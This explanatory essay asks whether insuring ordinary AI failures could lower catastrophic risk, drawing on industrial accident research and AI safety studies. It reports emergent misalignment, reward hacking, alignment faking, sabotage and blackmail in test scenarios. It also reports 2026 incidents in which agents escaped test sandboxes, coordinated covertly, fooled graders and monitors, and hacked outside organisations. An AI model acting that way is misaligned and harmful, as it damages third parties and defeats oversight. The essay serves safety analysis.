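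An injury rate gives no warning of this, because it counts a cut that needs stitches the same as a death. If a refinery had 100 recordable injuries one year and 80 the next, its rate would improve by 20 per cent even if three of the 80 were deaths. Three workers died at the Texas City refinery in 2004, one in a fall and two from hot water and steam burns. The refinery also had a $30 million fire that year after a furnace pipe burst.

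BP asked a panel led by former US secretary of state James Baker to examine safety at its American refineries. The panel distinguished personal safety, such as preventing falls and vehicle accidents, from process safety, which means preventing leaks, fires and explosions. In a statement reported by CBS News, it concluded that BP had improved personal safety and mistaken this for evidence that its process safety was acceptable. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) also warned that a period without process accidents does not necessarily mean all is well, because people become complacent and let safeguards decay.

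But there had been plenty of small process safety incidents to serve as warnings. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that the same stack had released flammable material eight times in the years before the explosion, and that the tower had overfilled during most of its earlier restarts. BP did not investigate these events. In August 2004 the refinery's process safety manager told colleagues that Texas City had $136 million of process safety losses so far that year, more than 90 per cent of the total for all BP's refineries, and that such accidents were easy to ignore because they were infrequent.

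The cost of fires and leaks at BP's Texas City refinery before the disaster would have warned an insurer that something was badly wrong, but only if the insurer kept those losses separate from cuts and falls. An insurer that set premiums by the number of injured workers would have offered the refinery a discount. The American workplace safety regulator made much the same mistake as BP. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*, it concentrated on sites with high injury rates and made only one planned process safety inspection of the refinery, in 1998.

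### Deepwater Horizon

The Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig that Transocean owned and BP leased, had gone seven years without an injury that kept a worker off the job. On 20 April 2010, while executives of both companies were on board, partly to praise that record, gas from the well exploded and killed 11 people, nine of them Transocean employees. Transocean later said that, by its own statistics, 2010 had been its best year ever for safety.

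The Deepwater Horizon disaster also had a similar precursor. In December 2009, a Transocean crew in the North Sea tested the barrier that kept oil and gas out of a well and concluded that it had held. The barrier then failed while they were replacing heavy drilling mud with seawater, as happened at Deepwater Horizon four months later, but the North Sea crew closed the well in time. The presidential commission that investigated the 2010 disaster found that the North Sea incident had cost Transocean more than £5 million and that the Deepwater Horizon's crew never received the lessons from it.

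The North Sea incident is one of the best examples for the view that insurable losses can warn of uninsurable ones. An insurer could easily have covered the £5 million loss, whereas the 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill cost BP more than $60 billion, probably three times the most that insurers could provide to one company. An insurer covering Transocean's whole fleet would have had a good reason to send the lessons to every rig, but it would have had to recognise that the incident mattered more than a much larger number of hand and foot injuries. The nuclear industry missed a similar chance to learn when a relief valve stuck open at an Ohio reactor 18 months before the Three Mile Island accident.

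### Railways, blood banks and mines

Studies of disasters start from events already known to have ended badly, and investigators looking back can nearly always find a warning. A better test of whether small accidents and disasters share causes is to compare the causes of many small and serious events in the same industry.

Wright compared the causes of 240 incidents at one British railway company. Somebody died or was injured in 17 of them, 25 caused damage, and 198 were near misses. She coded each incident for 21 possible causes, such as inattention, fatigue, poor maintenance and rule-breaking, and assigned 750 causes in total. Only three causes made up significantly different shares of the total at different levels of severity. Poor training, poor procedures, and "knowledge-based errors", the mistakes people make when they don't understand a situation well enough, were all more common in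 the accidents that killed or injured people.

Wright calls this qualified support for shared causes. With only 17 accidents in the most serious group, her tests could easily have missed real differences, and she used a strict threshold to avoid false positives. When she grouped the 21 causes into four broad types, technical faults and management problems such as training differed significantly between the severity groups at the usual 5 per cent level, but not at her stricter one.

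Another problem is that panels with expert witnesses examined the serious accidents, whereas many of the near misses were each reported confidentially by a single worker. The panels may have found bad training more often because they looked harder for it. Or accidents may become serious when people meet a situation nobody prepared them for, in which case near-miss reports would understate one of the most important causes of disaster. Wright's data don't show which explanation is right.

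Later railway research supports the same conclusion. Wright and van der Schaaf (2005), in *Near Miss Versus Accident Causation in the UK Rail Industry*, again used data from one British company, so their paper adds little independent evidence. Wright, Dabekaussen and van der Schaaf (2007), in *Predicting the causes of SPAD incidents*, studied trains that passed red signals in the Netherlands and found the same pattern of causes in accidents and near misses.

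That result is easy to explain, because when a driver misses a red signal, the same barrier has failed whether or not another train is coming. A barrier is anything that keeps a danger from causing harm, such as a signal, an alarm or a relief valve. The driver's tiredness or inattention comes before the event, and the position of the other train determines how bad the outcome is.

A study of blood transfusions by Kaplan, Battles and Mercer (1998), which Wright reviews, compared near misses with actual errors in 371 reports. The causes of near misses that could have killed or injured a patient did not differ significantly from those of errors that did. Among near misses and errors that could not have done any harm, the causes did differ. The researchers set a very strict threshold for a difference, which made similarity easier to find, so this evidence is only suggestive. It fits the safety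 researcher Andrew Hale's suggestion in 2000 that only near misses that could have become serious are likely to share causes with serious accidents, and that each type of accident has its own triangle.

In the largest study, *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, Yorio and Moore used data from 27,446 American mines between 2000 and 2012 to test whether a mine's lesser accidents in one year predicted a death there in the next. The table shows how much each additional event multiplied the odds of a death.

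| One more of these in a year | Odds of a death the next year | After allowing for hours worked and the other events |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | × 6.6 | × 1.37 |
| Injury that cost working days or put the miner on lighter duty | × 1.10 | No significant effect |
| Injury that needed only medical treatment | × 1.19 | No significant effect |
| Reportable event that injured nobody | × 1.08 | × 1.02 |

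The right-hand column matters most because it adjusts for mine size, and large mines have more of every kind of accident, including deaths. After Yorio and Moore made that adjustment, ordinary injuries no longer predicted deaths, but events that injured nobody still did. This makes sense given what mines must report when nobody is hurt, which includes roof falls, gas explosions, floods, fires that burn for more than half an hour and failures of the hoists that carry miners. All of these could have killed someone, and most are failures of a barrier.

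Each such event is associated with only about 2 per cent higher odds of a death the next year, so a mine with 20 more of them in a year than a similar mine would have odds about 49 per cent higher (1.02^20 ≈ 1.49). The study doesn't prove that preventing roof falls would prevent deaths, because badly run mines may have more of both. Still, it is the best evidence that dangerous events that hurt nobody predict deaths better than the number of minor injuries does.

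### What aviation has done with near misses

Aviation built its confidential reporting system, which insurers want to copy for AI, after a failure to share a warning. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood when they could safely descend. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake near the same mountain and narrowly missed it. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's. NASA opened the reporting system in 1976.

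Flying has become much safer since then. A joint team of American airlines, manufacturers and regulators reported that the risk of dying on a commercial flight in the United States fell by 83 per cent between 1998 and 2008, and credited its own safety programme, better aircraft and new rules. Nobody has measured how much of the fall came from near-miss reports, and the airlines also had strict regulators and very good records of every crash. The 1974 case does show that reports can reveal which procedures confuse pilots.

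Near-miss reporting also does nothing if nobody acts on the reports. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board then found 85 cases between October 2021 and December 2024 in which a helicopter and an airliner there had come within 1,500 feet of each other horizontally and 200 feet vertically, or about two a month. These near misses were close to ideal warnings, because they involved the same place, kinds of aircraft and missing barrier as the collision. The government already had the data but had left the helicopter route unchanged.

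### Which AI failures resemble which accidents

The evidence supports a narrower version of Heinrich's idea. Small accidents are informative about a disaster when they involve the failure of a barrier that should also prevent the disaster. If an insurer counts them together with a much larger number of unrelated accidents, the total can fall while the risk of disaster rises.

On this view, many of the AI failures that lead to claims today are like slips and falls.

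| Mostly informative about ordinary losses | Could be informative about much larger ones |
|---|---|
| A chatbot invents a refund policy | An agent uses a password that nobody gave it |
| A model reproduces a newspaper article | A model under test reaches computers outside the test |
| A hiring tool marks down older applicants | Monitoring software misses an action that an agent concealed |
| A search assistant makes a false accusation | A user gets past the filter on instructions for making weapons |

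Insurers can't tell which small AI failures could share causes with a catastrophe from the size of the loss, or even from what the system did. Suppose an agent deletes a customer's database. If the customer had allowed it to delete files and it misread an instruction, this was an ordinary error. If the customer had allowed it only to read files and it got around the restriction, the barrier that failed is one that would also have to hold against a more capable system. The loss would be the same in both cases, and a claims record that listed only "data loss, $400,000" would not distinguish them.

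A failed barrier matters only for the disasters it is supposed to prevent. A thousand incidents with shops' AI customer-service agents might reveal a weakness in a widely used permission system, but they would reveal little about an AI developer's own security unless the developer used that system.

### What an insurer would have to record

To tell the two kinds of failure apart, an insurer would need to know which safeguards should have stopped each incident, which failed, and which finally worked. It would need this for incidents that cost nothing as well as for claims.

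Suppose a developer's test environment has three safeguards, each meant to stop nine out of ten attempts by an AI agent to get out. Out of 10,000 attempts, 1,000 should get past the first safeguard, 100 past the second and 10 past the third. An insurer that saw only claims would learn about 10 events at most, but one that could see the logs could check the design long before anyone sued. If 500 attempts had passed the second safeguard instead of 100, the first two safeguards would probably share a weakness, such as the same stolen password. If the third shared it too and also stopped only half, 250 attempts would succeed instead of 10.

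The insurer would also need the total number of attempts, or at least how much the agents had been running. Without that information, a developer that used its agents ten times as much as last year would look ten times as dangerous. All developers would also have to describe incidents in the same way. Dabekaussen, van der Schaaf and Wright found in *Improving incident analysis in the Dutch railway sector* that the Dutch railway inspectorate's very detailed database had separate categories for each type of incident, so nobody could use it to compare causes between types. An AI database that recorded copyright claims, data leaks and escapes on three different forms would have the same problem.

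Judging how bad an incident could have been is harder. Wright found that British railway workers rated one in three of the problems they reported as serious enough to have killed someone. Some may have exaggerated so that managers would take them seriously, and others may have imagined everything going wrong at once. The administrators then tried their own scale for severity and frequency, but it proved unreliable. AI developers would be tempted to underrate their incidents, because a higher rating could mean a higher premium.

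An insurer could also discourage honest reporting by how it uses the reports. British train drivers lost their driving duties after passing three red signals, and Wright found that they gave investigators as little information as possible. BP's own inquiry into the 2004 furnace fire at Texas City concluded that the refinery's incentives might encourage people to hide mistakes. An insurer would create a similar incentive if it raised a developer's premium every time the developer reported a failed safeguard. It would do better to raise premiums for unreported failures that its inspectors found, though it would need inspectors capable of finding them.

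## Whether fixes for ordinary AI failures also prevent dangerous behaviour

Investigators can't rerun a refinery explosion with better-trained workers, but AI researchers can do something similar by copying a model, training the copies differently in one respect and comparing them. Several teams have used such experiments to test whether a small fault leads to dangerous behaviour, and whether repairing the fault removes the danger. Insurance's effect on catastrophic risk depends on the second question, because two problems can share a cause even though the cheapest remedy for one does nothing about the other.

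### A narrow fault that spreads

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model further on a narrow set of examples. In each example, an assistant wrote code with a security hole that the user hadn't asked for, and gave no warning. The model then misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code. It praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, according to *Conditional misalignment* (2026) by Dubiński, Betley and colleagues. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

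Betley's team also fine-tuned models on secure code, and on the same insecure code requested for teaching purposes. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) reports that neither dataset made the models misbehave broadly. So the insecure code alone was not enough to cause broad misbehaviour, and the models seem to have learned something from seeing the assistant give it to an unsuspecting user.

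Insecure code is an ordinary insurable failure, since a customer whose website is hacked because of it might sue the supplier. If such faults also lead to wider misbehaviour, an insurer that made developers clean up their training examples would reduce dangers it doesn't cover.

The effect is less common than the first reports suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein (*Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, 2026) point out that Betley's team found misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on eight questions it picked afterwards for their interesting results, but only 6 per cent on 48 questions it had chosen in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open models. Because any fine-tuning can slightly weaken safety training, they compared a copy of each model fine-tuned on insecure code with a copy fine-tuned on secure code, and ran the comparison twice. Only two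 of the 12 models were clearly worse after insecure code both times, and three more were worse in only one run.

The two exceptions were also among the largest models, each with more than 200 billion weights. One, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 3.1 points worse on a ten-point scale in one run and 4.4 points worse in the other. Frontier models are probably very large too, so these exceptions matter more for catastrophic risk than the smaller models that did not get worse.

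Giordani's explanation is that fine-tuning on insecure code eroded the model's safety training and let its older behaviour return. He compared three versions of one Qwen model: the original, the version with safety training, and that version after fine-tuning on insecure code. The fine-tuned version assigned harmful sentences about the same probability as the original did. If he is right, a business that adapts a model to its own work could weaken the model's protections without meaning to. That would give insurers a reason to ask customers about fine-tuning, although his evidence comes from one family of models.

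Schreiber and Goldstein also found that the wider misbehaviour usually appeared late, when the model had almost finished learning to write insecure code. In the seven runs where it appeared, stopping training earlier avoided it, but the model still kept 93 per cent of its new skill on average. Stopping early therefore removed most of the wider misbehaviour but hardly any of the insecure code. It would not reduce claims from hacked customers, so an insurer that looked only at claims would not reward it.

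### Models that learned to cheat

Developers often train models by reinforcement learning, which in coding means rewarding a model when its program passes a set of tests. A model can also earn the reward by fooling the tests, which researchers call reward hacking. A customer who bought a model that does this could receive software that passes every test but doesn't work, which might lead to an insurance claim.

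In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learned to cheat on coding tasks also misbehaved in other ways. According to the summary in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), the models faked agreement with their developers' aims, sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals.

Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment independently with Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. They gave it 103 coding problems with faulty tests that an honest solution would fail, and hinted at ways to cheat. Five training runs used this set-up, and others used the same problems with the loopholes closed. The researchers then tested the models in invented situations. In one, a model could use blackmail to stop a company from installing software that would detect the model's misbehaviour. In another, it could frame a human colleague to get a larger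 role.

The models became more willing to do such things as they learned to cheat. Models that never discovered cheating, or that trained with the loopholes closed, showed no such change. This is the best evidence that repairing an ordinary fault can also prevent dangerous behaviour. It is limited because the experiment used one fairly old model, a small set of problems, and situations that the researchers made up.

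Another remedy is inoculation prompting, in which the developer tells the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this case. Models told this still cheated, but in the other tests they behaved about as well as models that had never learned to cheat. Anthropic had already found the same and has used the technique on its own products. Another team, whose misbehaviour tests Jose and Stastny borrowed, saw no measurable benefit in the models it tried.

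Jose and Stastny then tried to get the same benefit without an instruction. They first trained the model on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a helpful way for developers to find weaknesses. After this training, the model's answers supported this view, even under hostile questioning. But the model also learned to reward hack faster, and it misbehaved more than models given no remedy. The four training runs with the documents had misbehaviour scores between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the five runs without them.

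| Remedy | Effect on the ordinary fault | Effect on wider misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Stop fine-tuning early | Insecure code almost unchanged | Mostly gone |
| Tell the model that cheating is acceptable during training | Cheating continues | About as low as in models that never cheated |
| Train on documents that approve of cheating | Cheating starts sooner | Worse |
| Close the loopholes | Cheating stops | Stays low |

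Only closing the loopholes would reduce both an insurer's claims and the wider danger. A developer that couldn't find every loophole could reasonably prefer one of the other remedies, but an insurer would have no financial reason to pay for them.

### Repairs that hold only in familiar tests

Anthropic's team also tried to repair its cheating models with ordinary, conversation-based safety training. The models then behaved well in chat-like tests, which cover the behaviour most customers see. They still misbehaved in some agentic tasks, in which a model uses software and acts on its own, and this misbehaviour is more dangerous. An insurer that had tested only the chatbot would have approved them.

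Dubiński and colleagues tested three common remedies for emergent misalignment: mixing harmless examples into the bad ones, adding harmless training afterwards, and inoculation prompting. All three made models look safe in the standard tests, but the misbehaviour returned when a question resembled the original training material. In one experiment, a fifth of GPT-4o's training examples were insecure code and the rest were harmless. The model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4 per cent of ordinary questions, but to 22.3 per cent of questions that resembled its coding examples.

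Training the model on 10,000 harmless examples after the insecure code worked much better. The rate on questions that resembled coding was 0.41 per cent, still ten times the rate on ordinary questions. The researchers think such remedies are worth using, as long as developers don't assume that a model that passes a test has been fixed. To choose tests that would reveal the problem, an insurer would need to know what was in the training data, which developers rarely share.

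Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, to follow written rules, including to be honest, avoid harm and never game a test. The model became less willing to help with some harmful requests and cheated less on simple written tasks. On a test of harmful acts by agents, however, two of the three trained versions did somewhat worse than the model without this training, and the third did about the same. This is a small example of a negative elasticity, since the training improved ordinary behaviour but slightly worsened dangerous behaviour in two of the three versions.

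The researchers then rewarded the models for breaking the rules. Halfway through this training, the treated models helped with 60 per cent of a set of harmful requests, compared with 82 per cent for the untreated model. By the end, the rates were nearly equal. Monitoring software also caught a smaller share of the treated models' cheating on coding tasks. So the earlier training delayed the bad behaviour and may have made some of it harder to detect.

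Few developers would reward rule-breaking on purpose, but a faulty coding task can reward it by accident. Results with ordinary later training are more encouraging. In 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI trained models not to take covert actions, meaning secret rule-breaking. Khursheed and colleagues cite this work as evidence that the effect of such training weakens only slightly when a model later learns other skills.

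In the Apollo study, as in any test of this kind, a model may behave well because it notices that it is being tested. Fewer covert actions could therefore mean that the model has become more honest or that it has become better at recognising tests, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which. This matters a great deal for a system that would act differently when nobody was checking, but hardly at all for a chatbot that misquotes prices, because it has no reason to do so only with real customers.

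### Automated safety researchers

In August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) raised the possibility that safety fixes will soon be cheap. In the study, teams of AI agents tried to repair ten faults in small open models. Some were ordinary, such as making up facts, social bias and leaking private information. Others, such as deception and power seeking, were closer to what people fear.

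Five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault in parallel. For up to 48 hours, each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip and saw its scores on three to five tests. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. They kept one further test for each fault hidden from the agents.

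The best-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden test for all ten faults. The gains also appeared in models up to 4.7 times as large, and mostly held up in longer conversations in which another AI system tried to provoke the bad behaviour. The agents beat the best proposals from 28 experienced human researchers on all seven faults that the humans tackled, taking 6.4 hours on average to do so. That comparison favours the agents, because the humans had up to eight hours for each idea and couldn't revise it after seeing results. But the agents cost about $4 an hour, against $150 for the humans. If fixes become that cheap, an insurer could ask for many more of them without losing customers.

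The main limit for catastrophic risk is that the researchers didn't check whether a fix for made-up facts reduced deception, only whether a fix for deception did so in new settings. They warn that fixing one fault can worsen another, and when they moved to larger models they had the agents improve ten kinds of behaviour together. In one such trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours training an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The trained model scored 65 per cent in safety conversations, close to the 72 per cent scored by the version Anthropic released. The researchers measured only those ten faults and didn't test whether the gains would survive long training on other tasks.

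#### Discounts for a single test

One result in the study is a warning to insurers against relying on a single test. A team of agents worked on prompt injection and was scored on one public test. Its best method closed 71 per cent of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score. On two other tests of prompt injection, the method closed 2 per cent of the gap on one and made performance 12 per cent worse on the other.

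The researchers repeated this with jailbreaks, which are attempts by users to talk a model out of its safety rules. Three teams each tried to improve results on a different test, and all three succeeded. When the researchers ran each team's best method on three other tests, the average change was close to zero. Some of the methods they rejected had scored very well by refusing almost everything. The worst complied with only 6 per cent of harmless requests, while the researchers required at least 58 per cent.

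An insurer that offered a discount for a high score on one published jailbreak test would encourage developers to train their models to pass that test. Customers would soon complain if a model refused everything, but they wouldn't notice if it had only learned to pass the test. The insurer would do better to use several tests, keep at least one secret and replace it often.

Scores can also mislead when nobody cheats. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated safety research could produce convincing work with serious errors that neither people nor AI systems notice. The danger is greatest when results are hard to score, as they are in most research on preventing catastrophe. Chen and colleagues did catch automated researchers cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. None of the methods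 that Chen and colleagues reported came from those attempts.

### What ordinary scores predict

An insurer can't run an experiment on every customer, so it would like a score that predicts dangerous behaviour. But many safety scores measure how capable a model is. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) gave each of 26 chat models a capability score that combined its results on general tests of knowledge and reasoning, then checked how closely scores on various safety tests followed it. Two popular measures of whether people like a model's answers had correlations of 79 and 62 per cent with capability. For comparison, the maths scores of the two main American college entrance exams have a correlation of about 82 per cent with each other.

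A discount based on such a score would go to the most capable models, which could also do the most damage if they misbehaved. Suppose a weak model tries to copy itself to another computer in 5 per cent of tests and never succeeds, while a stronger one tries in 1 per cent and succeeds half the time. The stronger model would have the better safety score even though it was the only one that managed to copy itself.

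*Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) provides the best recent evidence that ordinary and dangerous behaviours are correlated. It put 24 models through 904 conversations in which behaving well meant giving something up, testing 37 behaviours that ranged from protecting privacy to strategic deception. Models that did well on one behaviour usually did well on the others. A single common factor accounted for 60 per cent of the variation, and strategic deception correlated with it most strongly.

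The common factor also had a correlation of 0.72 with general capability among the 19 models for which Petrova and Burden had both figures. Capability could therefore account for about half of the factor's variation (0.72² ≈ 0.52). Much of the rest may reflect how much each developer spends on safety, because a company that trains carefully against flattery probably also trains carefully against deception. Petrova and Burden accept that their data can't rule this out.

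Whether fixes for ordinary failures also prevent dangerous behaviour matters less for pricing insurance than for preventing harm. A car insurer can charge garage owners less if they have fewer accidents, even if building a garage makes nobody a better driver. Similarly, an insurer could use a model's everyday behaviour to estimate how carefully its developer works. But a developer that improved only that behaviour to earn the discount would be no safer, and the behaviour would soon stop predicting risk.

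Self-preservation was the one behaviour that didn't fit the pattern, with a slightly negative link (−0.11) to the common factor. A high score on the study's scale means good behaviour, so the negative link would suggest that better-behaved models did slightly worse on self-preservation. Petrova and Burden read it the opposite way, as showing that better-behaved models try less hard to preserve themselves. With 24 models, a figure this small could easily be chance. Either way, an insurer could not infer from good ordinary behaviour that a model would accept being switched off.

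*PropensityBench* (2025) reached a different result. It tested whether models under pressure would choose dangerous tools, and found that their general capability had little to do with it. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79 per cent on the benchmark's measure of risky choices. Models also chose dangerous tools more often when the tools' names didn't reveal the danger, which suggests that some had learned to avoid alarming words rather than harmful consequences. The two studies used different models and situations, so it is hard to say which would better describe a new model, and their disagreement is a reason not to base a premium on either.

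Asking a model what it would do is even easier, but probably a worse way to judge its safety. The models that Jose and Stastny trained on approving documents expressed the right opinions about cheating and then behaved badly. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) adds that current safety training often suppresses dangerous outputs without removing the underlying abilities. Cyber insurers have already learned that a company's answers reveal little about its security, and a model's answers about itself deserve even less trust.

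### What an insurer could require

The experiments give different support to the controls that an insurer might write into a policy.

| Control | Ordinary harm it targets | Evidence that it also reduces dangerous behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Output filter | Harmful or false answers that reach a user | None from these experiments, which changed the models themselves |
| High score on one public jailbreak test | Misuse by customers | Gains failed to carry over even to other jailbreak tests |
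| Several tests, some of them secret | The faults tested | Good evidence for the same fault in new settings, almost none for other faults |
| Closing loopholes in training tasks | Software that passes its tests but doesn't work | Good in one independent experiment, though only in artificial situations |
| Reporting of reward hacking | The same | Indirect, because cheating and wider misbehaviour rose together |
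| Containment | Data that an agent deletes or leaks | Untested here, but it should work whatever the model's aims are |

A filter can stop a user from getting dangerous instructions from a model, but it doesn't change the model, so it can't reduce the model's tendency to deceive.

Containment doesn't depend on a model's aims, but none of these experiments measured how often it fails. A model that is good at finding loopholes in its coding tasks may also be good at finding ways out of its container, so a developer that relies on containment still has a reason to stop its models from learning to cheat.

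Reporting reward hacking is the most promising addition, because developers can count it during training, long before a customer makes a claim. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, a rise in this cheating was a good predictor of wider misbehaviour. But the rate alone isn't enough for an insurer, because models that had been told cheating was acceptable cheated just as much and didn't become dangerous. A developer should also report how it presented the task and what it did when it found cheating. Khursheed and colleagues' result on monitoring means that a developer could report no cheating because its monitors missed it.

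An insurer could replace charges for reported cases with a discount for developers that let an inspector plant loopholes in their training tasks and check whether the developers find them. A developer that found nine out of ten planted loopholes would probably find most accidental ones too, whereas a low count of reported cases could mean either good tasks or poor monitoring.

The advice about training tasks applies only to developers and to businesses that fine-tune models themselves. Most current buyers of AI insurance could at most ask their suppliers for the results.

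### Measuring the elasticity

None of these studies reports the elasticity required by Weil's formula for near-miss damages. Part of it can be measured, and Chen and colleagues have already done most of the preparation. Their agents found a good repair for each of ten faults. Researchers could apply each repair to a separate fresh copy of the same model and test every copy for all ten faults. That would produce 90 measurements of how a repair for one fault affects another fault.

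With five copies for each repair and half an hour of training per copy, the training would take only about 25 hours on one chip. The comparison group would need the same amount of harmless training, since Schreiber and Goldstein's work shows that any kind of fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour. If the repair for made-up facts reduced them by 40 per cent and power seeking by 4 per cent, the elasticity for that pair would be 0.1.

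Testing would cost more, because dangerous behaviour is rare. Suppose a precaution cuts expected claims by 20 per cent, and agents without it do something dangerous in 1 per cent of test runs. If the precaution lowers that to 0.9 per cent, dangerous behaviour falls by 10 per cent, so the true elasticity is 0.5. But with 10,000 test runs in each group, the estimate could fall anywhere between about −0.8 and 1.8 by chance. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect, researchers would need roughly 150,000 runs in each group. At $2 a run, the 300,000 runs would cost $600,000, which a large insurer or developer could afford, but runs that last for days would cost far more.

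A careful version would repeat the tests after further ordinary training and include tasks that resemble the original training material. One team should also plant a hidden fault in some copies of the models, and another team should try to remove it without knowing what it is. The researchers could then check the results against a known fault, which they can't do when they test an ordinary model for deception.

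Even then, the experiment would measure only how a precaution affects dangerous behaviour in tests. Estimating the elasticity of uninsurable risk also requires an estimate of how much of that risk comes from behaviour the tests can detect. If half of it does, an elasticity of 0.5 in the tests becomes 0.25 at most, even if everything else carries over perfectly. If most of the risk comes from systems that recognise tests and hold back dangerous behaviour until they are over, the elasticity could be close to zero however well the experiment went.

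## What the AI incidents of 2026 show about near misses

Laboratory experiments put models in invented situations, but in 2026 AI agents broke into real organisations' computers during training or testing. Nobody died, but the agents harmed outsiders in ways no person had intended. Insurance can guard against catastrophe only if such near misses come first, someone reports them, and developers then change what they do.

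### An outage before the break-in

Hugging Face is a website where people share AI models and data. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack, and each agent ran in a sealed environment that should have had no internet access. Agents got out, found one another and spent several days breaking into Hugging Face. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Most were trying to fool the software that scored their test. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords, in OpenAI's own systems.

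OpenAI had several warnings. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) dates the first unauthorised message between agents to 12 May, during training, and the first unauthorised internet access to 26 May. An internal team noticed both kinds of behaviour in late May. Axios reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June and on-call staff let the evaluation continue.

On 4 July the agents' heavy traffic knocked out the internal software server they were using as a message board. OpenAI's security team blocked one route the agents had used, removed exposed passwords and rebuilt the server, which accidentally wiped the message board. The managers who handled the outage didn't know the agents had been using the server to talk to each other. Testing resumed, the agents had a new message board by 8 July, and three days later they were running code at Hugging Face.

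This supports the idea that small failures come before large ones, because the same barrier failed in May and July. BP had similar warnings at Texas City. But an outage is an ordinary failure, and OpenAI's repair restored the service without removing the danger. An insurer that had paid for the outage would probably have been satisfied with the repair.

An insurer that knew about the events in May could have asked for better precautions. OpenAI already had software that reads models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring with hindsight. In a later experiment, models were over 100 times less likely to attack computer infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's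 normal instructions and controls. OpenAI already had these precautions, so using them would probably have cost little compared with the delays that followed.

### What Anthropic found when it looked

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July. According to iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, people familiar with the investigation said that OpenAI noticed the attack only well after it had ended and the FBI had learned of it.

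Anthropic began checking its hacking tests on 23 July and had found three break-ins by the next day. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the break-ins to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but they did. One model took passwords and reached a database holding several hundred rows of a real company's data. Another published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real computers. The third broke into a company's systems but stopped when it worked out that the company was real. Anthropic managed to contact two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

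Anthropic first searched 141,006 test runs and found six that led to three break-ins, or about one run in 23,500. An insurer would need a rate like this to price the risk, but the count was incomplete. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR to review, Anthropic found a fourth break-in, from January, that the first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

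In July Anthropic considered the break-ins closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, but after a longer investigation it concluded that the models had also reasoned with a bias towards continuing and had acted recklessly. Mythos 5, the model that published the malicious package, repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic's researchers replayed the episode with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable.

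An insurer that recorded these incidents in July would have labeled them "misconfigured test" and asked for better network settings. That would have been good advice, since the break-ins required internet access, but it wouldn't have made the model less reckless. An insurer also couldn't rely entirely on software that monitors a model's reasoning. Anthropic found that one such monitor would have missed Mythos 5's attack because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the targets as fake.

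### Twelve weeks until an email

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending on 18 June (19 June in Australia). The agent tried and failed to get private data from one Australian agency, then hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system, and took public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

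The Hugging Face attack prompted a review of old runs, and by 12 August OpenAI had recorded the breach internally. On 10 September it emailed a public address for security tips at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Staff first looked at it a day and a half later, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered without the email. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* adds that OpenAI had by then told more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents involving its agents.

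The 2026 incidents suggest that near misses are fairly common with today's agents, which helps proposals that depend on them. But the systems involved were clumsy, and Anthropic found that its models never tried to hide what they had done. We can learn little from their failures about how often a system would cause a near miss if it could recognise a test and wait. No catastrophe has followed the incidents, so they can't show that near misses would come before one.

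### Who lost money

| | Hugging Face | Anthropic's tests | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who noticed first | Hugging Face | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure | OpenAI, in a review of old runs |
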